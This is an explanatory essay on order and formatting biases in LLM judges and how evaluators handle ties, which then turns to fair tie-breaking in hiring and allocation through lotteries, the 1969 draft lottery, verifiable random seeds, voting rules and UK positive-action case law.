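In the last three pairs, the judge's most probable verdict is always the answer shown first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, so all three pairs would be recorded as ties. Averaging the probabilities recovers the preference for X in the second pair, but it also makes Y the winner of the last pair by a margin too small to trust. Averaging the verdicts also produces a tie, because each answer wins once.

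Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on RewardBench, counting a tie as half right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first. The conflicting verdicts therefore contained useful information. A judge that rarely contradicts itself gains less from combining the probabilities first. In a similar test without written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 90.5%.

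Naming more winners also produces more confident mistakes. The squared error is 1 for a wrong winner, 0.25 for a tie and 0 for a right winner. If the judge is right with probability *p*, naming a winner gives an average error of 1 − *p*, which is lower than the error for a tie only when *p* is above 75%. In the Llama test, naming winners raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, while keeping the averaged judgment as a number gave 0.222. An evaluator who has probabilities should therefore keep the 0.60 in the second pair and not round it to a win or a tie.

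### Shuffling longer lists

An evaluator needs only a few of the 120 possible orders of a five-option list. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues averaged each text's score over the ten orders in their rubric study, the result agreed better with human ratings than a single reading did. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Ten readings in the *same* order gave only 8%, because at a temperature of zero they mostly repeat one another.

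Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones, within the study's margin of error, in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Varying the order improved agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong lean, but it never detectably reduced it.

Changing the prompt reduced the position effect much less. An instruction to ignore the order of the scores left the effect at 99% of its original size, and asking for a step-by-step check left it at 92%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut it to 66%. Neither the instruction nor written reasoning can replace changing the order, though the *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends both.

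### Subtracting the lean

Judging every pair twice doubles the cost. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each judge's lean toward the option that comes first, using all its verdicts, and subtracts it. The model is similar to the earlier sum for an AI judge. The log-odds that the judge picks X are *q* + *b* when X comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second, where *q* comes from the content and *b* is the lean.

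In the second pair above, the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 correspond to log-odds of about 2.20 and −0.85. Half their sum gives *q* = 0.68, and half their difference gives *b* = 1.52. Without the lean, X would win 66% of the time, compared with 60% from averaging. X is preferred under both methods, but averaging moves the result towards 50%, and the shift grows with the lean. The difference matters when an evaluator wants to know how strong a preference is, or pools judges with different leans.

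An evaluation can estimate the judge's lean towards first place, *b*, even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The differences in quality cancel around this loop, so the three log-odds of the first answer winning add up to 3*b*. The method fails if a script compares every chatbot with one baseline and always shows the baseline first, because there is no loop and a lean towards first place can't be distinguished from a better baseline. Swapping the order of some pairs solves the problem.

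Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped only 5% of the pairs. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's choices, while theirs remained stable.

Subtraction assumes that a judge's lean is constant. If the lean reverses between tasks, as in the earlier example of coding and writing questions, the estimate for a balanced mixture will be close to zero, so subtracting it will correct almost nothing. Judging each pair in both orders still works, because it cancels whatever lean applies to that pair.

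### Models in which order cannot matter

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes position encoding and causal attention, the two parts of a language model that let order affect a verdict. Every option starts at the same position number, and tokens in one option cannot attend to tokens in another. The model's answer can still attend to all the options.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, an ordinary Gemma 2B model fine-tuned for the test averaged 55.2% over all orders of the options but got only 23.7% of questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 57.8% in every order. A majority vote of the ordinary model's answers across all orders scored 58.9%, but this takes 24 runs for a question with four options.

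An evaluator cannot apply Set-LLM or Set-Based Prompting to the closed models behind most leading judges. Set-LLM also needs further training, which Set-Based Prompting avoids, as McIlroy-Young explains in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024). Egressy and Stühmer tested Set-LLM with models of up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, not on judging long answers. They had to run the models in 32-bit precision because rounding could otherwise make the results depend on order again. Even with these methods, two options can receive exactly equal scores, in which case the decoder's tie-breaking rule picks one.

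### A tie-breaker that moves with the answer

Removing order effects does not remove a judge's preference for length or formatting, because an answer keeps its length and formatting in either order. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no number of comparisons alone can separate such a preference from quality. The evaluator has to show the judge the same content in two styles or check the correction against some trusted labels.

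Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and made a second version of each with source titles and citation marks but no new information. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons and never chose the plain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%, and both called nearly all the rest ties. The researchers showed the pairs in both orders, so averaging over orders would not have removed the preference for citations.

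The preference for citations worked much like a tie-breaking rule. It decided between equivalent answers but almost never outweighed a moderate difference in quality in a separate set of 100 pairs. In these pairs, both versions gave the right final answer, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step needed to support it. Two people independently preferred the plain version in 91 of the pairs. With the ordinary prompt, all three judges chose the plain version at least 99.5% of the time.

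### When debiasing creates the wrong ties

Zhao and colleagues then tried stricter prompts. The table shows how often each judge still chose the better, plain answer in those 100 pairs:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Ignore citation formatting | Correctness first, then support | Tie if the final answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
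| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The prompt in the last column is deliberately extreme, since the judge must ignore missing support when the final answers match. The column before it is more worrying, because Claude declared a tie 28.5% of the time even though that prompt lets the judge use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker. Claude appears to have declared a tie in at least one order for 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had also seen a tie in only about five of those.

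For other pairs, a tie was the right answer. With the strictest prompt, each of the three commercial judges called a tie on all 200 equivalent pairs. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific than the cited one, and at least one person called a tie in 96 of them. GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons with the ordinary prompt, but called a tie in 99% with the correctness-first prompt.

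A high tie rate can therefore mean that a judge has stopped rewarding decoration or has stopped detecting quality. Zhao and colleagues call the second problem a loss of resolution. Suppose chatbot X gives the better answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and Y in 400. A judge that detects every difference reports 600 to 400. A judge that calls a tie in a random 85% of pairs and is right about the rest reports 90 wins for X, 60 for Y and 850 ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot gives 515 to 485, so X's lead shrinks from 200 to 30.

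Calling a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers carries the same risk. The tie is correct if the answers are equally good, but one may be better by less than the judge's lean toward a position. A judge with a stronger lean will produce more ties on the same answers, so its tie rate depends on the judge as well as the chatbots.

Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost resolution with two calls. In the first, the judge rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields, such as the supporting facts and any missing support, and leaves out the citations. In the second, it compares the records. The four judges in the table chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. Because the record has a field for missing support, the judge may do much of its judging in the first call. The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call.

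### Does shuffling only change who benefits?

Yin and colleagues object that randomising the order "simply randomizes the option that benefits from the bias". This is true of a single decision. If a hiring tool compares two finalists once, a random order gives each the same chance of being listed in the favoured position, but that position can still decide who is chosen.

Over many comparisons between the same two chatbots, neither keeps the advantage, but the noise has a price. If X would win a share *w* of comparisons on content, and order decides a share *s* at random, X wins

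1/2 + (1 − *s*)(*w* − 1/2).

When *w* is 60% and *s* is 40%, X wins 56% of the comparisons. The right chatbot still leads, but the evaluator needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect the lead with the same confidence.

Yin and colleagues also warn that averaging can give every option an equal score when the lean is strong. This applies to verdicts averaged at a temperature of zero, and their remedy, described earlier, is to repeat the question at a higher temperature. If the evaluator can see the probabilities, one call in each order gives the same information.

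Averaging still fails when a judge very strongly favors one position. If the judge gives X a probability of 0.999 when X is first and 0.002 when it is second, the average is 0.5005. Subtracting the position bias in log-odds would put X at about 59%, but that figure depends on whether the small probability is 0.002 or 0.001, and few judges are accurate at that scale. Using a different judge would be better. Yin and colleagues also suggest treating a strong order effect as a sign that a pair needs further evaluation or a human decision.

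### A default for alignment evaluations

Most alignment evaluations use a fixed set of scenarios, and a single verdict can matter as evidence about a model's values or as a training label. In these evaluations, the evaluator should judge every pair in both orders and average the probabilities, or average several sampled verdicts if the probabilities are unavailable. For longer lists, three to five random orders are a reasonable start. Repeating a sample of comparisons in the same order shows how much of the disagreement between orders is due to chance.

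The evaluator should also include some pairs that people consider equivalent and some in which people see a moderate difference. A good judge calls ties in the first group and picks winners in the second. Without both groups, an evaluator who makes the prompt stricter cannot tell whether the judge has improved.

The evaluation should report how many pairs each side won in both orders, how many the first or second position won both times, and how many the judge declared ties. It should also show how much the unresolved pairs could change the result. Suppose model X wins 90 of 200 pairs in both orders, Y wins 70, and the verdicts conflict in 40. Splitting the 40 evenly gives X 55%, but its share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the ranking depends on how the evaluator handles those pairs. If X had won 110 and Y 50, X would have at least 55% however the conflicts were handled.

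Judging every pair twice is not always worth the cost. Suppose the evaluator can afford *N* calls, has plenty of prompts, and wants only the overall win rate of two similar models. Judging *N* different pairs once, in random order, gives that rate a variance of 1/(4*N*). Judging *N*/2 pairs in both orders gives *c*/(2*N*), where *c* is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times. New pairs are therefore the better use of the money whenever *c* is above one half. With 2,000 calls and *c* at 80%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with new pairs and 1.4 with swaps. (This assumes a judge that never declares a tie and gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt.)

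Even then, the evaluator should swap the order of a sample of pairs, because judges differ so much in how order affects them. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* estimated a lean of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means the judge favours the second summary. A pilot of a few hundred pairs would easily distinguish two such judges. Rewriting both answers before judging is much more expensive, so it makes most sense for a sample in which formatting may be deciding the result.

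Some pairs will still be tied after all this. Evaluators can report them as ties because, unlike an employer with one job to fill, they do not have to choose a winner.

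## When a tie is real, should chance decide?

If no further measurement would separate two finalists for one job, a fresh random draw is usually the fairest way to choose, as long as outsiders can check it. The employer could instead use a fixed order, a hash of each person's identifier, or another criterion that it states in advance.

| Rule | Same result if repeated? | Who keeps losing? | Main weakness |
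|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, such as the alphabet | Yes | Those late in the order | Position may go with a trait |
| Fresh lottery | Only with a recorded seed | Nobody in particular | Someone can fake or botch the draw |
| Hash of an identifier | Yes | Those with unlucky hashes, if systems share the hash | People may choose their identifiers to suit it |
| Stated criterion | Yes | Those who do badly on the criterion | The criterion needs a defence, and may tie too |

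Researchers often break ties by a fixed order because it makes results repeatable. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of how language models vote, gives every tie for first place to the option highest in one registered order. When options tie for elimination, it removes the one lowest in that order, so both rules favor the same options.

### The case for a lottery

Like any rule for exact ties, a lottery leaves the chooser no worse off. In the earlier housing example, it would give each of the 25 tied people a 72% chance of getting one of the 18 remaining places.

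Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that chance should also decide many cases where the scores differ. They start from John Broome's account of claims, which are what people are owed as a matter of fairness. On this view, a person still has a claim when someone else's is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would survive with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance, while a lottery weighted by their claims gives them chances of 51% and 49%.

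Jain and colleagues also consider an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, which they adapt to patients with survival chances of 0.99 and 0.01. If the second patient won the lottery, the result would be very unfair to the first. Yet the average cost is the same as before. When the chances are *p* and 1 − *p*, the weaker patient wins with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance of survival is then lower by 2*p* − 1:

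expected loss = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The average loss is 0.0098 for both pairs, or about one extra death in every hundred draws. Since it is the same for both, Hooker's objection must rest instead on the rare draw in which a patient who would almost certainly have lived loses the kidney to one who will almost certainly die.

Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. The strongest candidates get places outright, the weakest get none, and a weighted lottery decides among those near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss data about people at risk of staying unemployed for at least a year, with enough places for a quarter of them. Half the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, and a lottery among the next quarter of the list filled the rest. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell by only 0.8%.

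A lottery may worsen decisions even less than the scores suggest, because the scores are uncertain. Jain and colleagues point to a US census dataset often used to test predictions of income. For 95% of the people in it, the dataset includes both a high earner and a low earner with exactly the same recorded features as that person. A model that uses only those features cannot tell these high and low earners apart, however many decimal places its scores have.

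They exclude criminal justice because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals and each has a right to be judged separately on the evidence.

### Reasons and discretion

A rejected applicant may find losing a draw harder to accept than being given a reason. But in a real tie there is no reason based on merit, and "your surname comes later" is no better an explanation than a lost draw. The employer can still explain what it measured, why the candidates tied and how the draw worked.

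Giving decision-makers more discretion to weigh reasons can also make the outcome less fair. Before 1969, local boards in the United States had wide discretion over whom to draft for the Vietnam War. Poor men, Black men and high-school graduates were drafted at higher rates, according to *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019). President Lyndon Johnson had proposed a lottery in 1967, saying that only random selection among equally eligible men approached "complete fairness". Opponents worried that the plan would affect the recruitment of volunteers and officers but did not object to the randomness, according to *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971).

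### The draft lottery of 1969

On December 1, 1969, officials drew the 366 possible birthdays from a glass bowl to decide the order in which they would draft men, but they had mixed the dates poorly. They had put the dates into capsules one month at a time, pushing each new month into the earlier ones in a wooden box, so January's capsules were mixed 11 times and December's only once. They then shook the box and poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them again. The people who drew the capsules mostly took them from the top.

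In a fair draw, each month's average place in the order would be about 183.5. January's was 201.2 and December's was 121.5, so men born in December tended to be called much earlier. Starr's *Nonrandom Risk* (1997) reports that 109 of the 183 birthdays in the second half of the year were among those called first, compared with 74 of the 183 in the first half. A fair draw would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 draws.

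The military had made a similar mistake in 1940, when officials poured in numbered capsules about a hundred at a time. Fienberg reports that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

A group led by the statistician John Tukey proposed fixing the lottery by drawing twice, first to match each birthday with an arbitrary number and then to match those numbers with places in the order. If either draw is fair and independent of the other, the final order is fair, even if the other draw is biased. Tukey compared this with two people who each toss a coin and bet on whether the coins match. Even if one coin has two heads, a fair second coin keeps the odds even. The Selective Service adopted the group's approach, and Starr finds no sign of bias in the next lottery.

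Tukey also warned that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result". On the same day in 1969, officials drew the letters of the alphabet to break ties between men with the same birthday. Only three of the first 13 letters came from the first half of the alphabet. A fair draw would be at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 1.7% of the time, so the result looks suspicious but proves little. To check the draw, we would need to know how the officials mixed the letters. They also kept the same letter order for later lotteries, which turned one random draw into a fixed rule.

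### A draw that anyone can repeat

A computer can shuffle names without physical mixing. It generates numbers that look random from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. An employer that publishes the seed, the program and the list of tied applicants (under code names, if necessary) lets anyone repeat the draw. This answers the objection that lotteries make results hard to reproduce.

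Publishing the seed afterwards does not prevent cheating. In a tie between two people, an organiser who secretly tries five seeds has a 97% chance of finding one that picks the person they favour. The organiser therefore has to fix the list and the program first, then take the seed from a source that nobody involved controls.

*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes such a method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The organisers announce in advance which public numbers they will use. Eastlake recommends the winning numbers from particular government lotteries, since anyone who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money. An earlier version, *Verifiable Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2000), warns that when several sources are combined, someone with a little influence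 over the last number could work out the effect of each possible value and push for one that suits them. The last source should therefore be the hardest to influence.

In the mailing-list thread *On 3797 alternatives* (2023), Christian Huitema suggested a quicker method than waiting for a lottery. The organiser publishes hashes of several secret seeds before announcing the list and reveals a seed when it is needed. Anyone can then check that the seed matches its hash. But the organiser knows the seeds in advance, so somebody else should control the list.

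### When a hash brings back the same losers

A hash of an applicant's email address also gives a repeatable order, and it has no obvious connection with ethnicity or gender. But if many employers use the same hash, an applicant whose address ranks low will keep losing ties, much as an applicant whose surname comes late in the alphabet does under alphabetical order.

Suppose ten employers break ties with the same hash function, the lower hash loses, and an applicant ties with a different rival at each employer. The applicant loses all ten ties if their hash is the lowest of the 11, and the probability of that is 1 in 11. If each employer instead made its own random draw, as in the earlier coin example, the probability of losing all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

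Adding the job's reference number to the text before hashing it gives tied applicants a new order for each job. The hash that Guo and colleagues used works similarly, so a product that loses a tie for one user can win it for another. But if applicants know the formula in advance, they can try several email addresses and apply with the one that ranks best. An employer can prevent this by hashing each address together with a public seed that appears only after applications close. Anyone can repeat the resulting draw, and it doesn't depend on the order of the file.

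Making a new random draw for each tie can cause problems *within* a single decision. *How to break ties?*, a guide for cities whose residents vote on public projects, describes a counting method that officials run several times with different budgets. It advises them to draw one order for tied projects and use it in every run, so that any change in the winners comes from the budget and not from a new draw.

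### Can people exploit the rule?

Random tie-breaking is neutral between candidates, as *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) points out, but this doesn't make it better at resisting manipulation. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, compared it with breaking ties by a fixed, publicly known order under two voting rules. In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins. In majority judgment, voters grade every candidate, and the one with the highest median grade wins.

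They assumed that voters lie only when it helps them, and looked for the worst stable outcome, in which nobody can gain by changing their own vote. They then divided the honest winner's true score by the true score of the candidate who wins this way. With four candidates and scores rescaled to run from 1 to 4, a ratio of 1 means that manipulation does no damage, and 4 is the worst possible. Their formulas give:

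| Voting rule | Fixed order | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Majority judgment with ten grades | 3.67 | 2.75 |

A fixed order limits the damage better under plurality, and a random draw does so under majority judgment. (The paper's abstract has these results the wrong way round, but its theorems and conclusion agree with the table.)

A random draw can trap plurality voters. Suppose ten people all like Z best. Five of them like X second and Y least, and the other five like Y second and X least. If the first five vote for X and the others vote for Y, a coin decides between X and Y. Any voter who switches to Z makes the candidate they like least win, so nobody switches, and Z gets no votes. If a fixed order gives ties to X instead, the supporters of Y gain nothing by voting for Y, so they can vote honestly for Z, and the trap disappears.

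These are worst cases, and random draws do better on other measures. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) examines rules that award points for each place on a ballot. Under these rules, a voter cannot improve their best or worst possible result by lying if every tied candidate has some chance of winning the draw.

The person who chooses the tie-breaking rule could also exploit it. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) examines whether someone who has seen the votes could choose a rule that makes a particular candidate win. This is quick to compute for some voting systems and, in the worst case, very hard for others. In a simple tie for one job, choosing a rule that selects a particular candidate is trivial, so the employer should fix the rule before anyone knows who has tied.

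### A further criterion

A stated criterion lets the chooser give a reason. *How to break ties?* recommends choosing the cheapest of the tied projects, then the one with the most original votes, and drawing lots only if projects are equal on both. In simulations based on 480 sets of election data from Polish cities, officials would have needed lots in 0.15% of cases. Cost is easy to defend here because a cheaper project leaves more money for others. Many convenient criteria are harder to defend; preferring the earliest application, for example, may favour people with more free time.

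British law allows a much more contentious criterion, a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010* lets an employer prefer a candidate because of such a characteristic if people who share it are under-represented or at a disadvantage. The candidate must be "as qualified as" the rival, the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be a proportionate way of addressing the problem. The government's explanatory notes on *Section 159* say that being equally qualified depends on all the criteria for the job, including suitability, competence and academic results.

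The notes also rule out automatic preference and require employers to consider each case on its merits. A hiring program that gave every tie to the under-represented group would therefore probably break the law, even if the scores were exactly equal.

### How 127 candidates became equal

In 2017, Cheshire Police interviewed 182 applicants for constable, and 127 passed. The force had 85 places to fill and treated all 127 as equal. It first chose candidates who were women, from ethnic minorities, LGBT or disabled, then people who already worked for the force. It filled the remaining places by scores from an earlier assessment. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man without a disability, passed the interview but did not get a place.

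Furlong won his discrimination claim. In *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, a judgment from 2019, the employment tribunal accepted that the force had good grounds to think some groups were under-represented, but not that 127 people were equally qualified. The interviewers had recorded detailed evidence about each candidate, describing one as a weak pass and another as borderline, while a third had scored 27 out of 33. The force also undermined its claim that the candidates were equal by going back to assessment scores to fill the last places. The tribunal found that the force had in effect operated a policy of preference, that its approach was disproportionate, and that Furlong would probably have got a job without it.

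A later tribunal ruled against Thames Valley Police, which had given a minority-ethnic sergeant a detective inspector's job without a competitive process, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Positive discrimination*. An employer that has not compared the candidates has no basis for saying they are tied.

### How wide should a tie be?

The Cheshire force created its tie by reducing detailed interview results to pass or fail, just as rounding to one decimal put Cole level with Ames and Bose. A lottery among the 127 would have avoided favouring anyone for a protected trait and given each candidate a 67% chance of a place. But it would still have ignored the interview evidence, and Furlong could have lost to someone the interviewers thought barely suitable. Ignoring larger differences creates more ties, so whoever sets that threshold also affects how many decisions the tie-breaking rule settles.

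According to official guidance quoted in the judgment, if the pass mark is 70%, candidates who score 71% and 91% are not generally equal. A legal adviser to the European Court of Justice had called absolute equality between candidates a fiction. Neither the guidance nor the adviser specified how close two candidates must be to count as equal.

An employer can base that line on how much its scores vary when it repeats the assessment. Jain and colleagues tried a form of this on the Swiss data, training 11 versions of each type of model on different samples. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by every version got a place outright. Anyone ranked there by only some versions entered a lottery, with better odds the more versions chose them.

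| Type of model | People in the lottery | Places filled by lottery | Success rate without a lottery | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.8% | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 15.0% | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 39.0% | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The success rate is the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. The lottery lowered it only slightly with the first two models, but the decision tree's versions disagreed so often that chance filled almost three quarters of the places. Measuring the noise makes the width of a tie easier to defend, but the width still depends on which model the employer chose. If the model is unstable, improving the assessment may help applicants more than a fair draw would.
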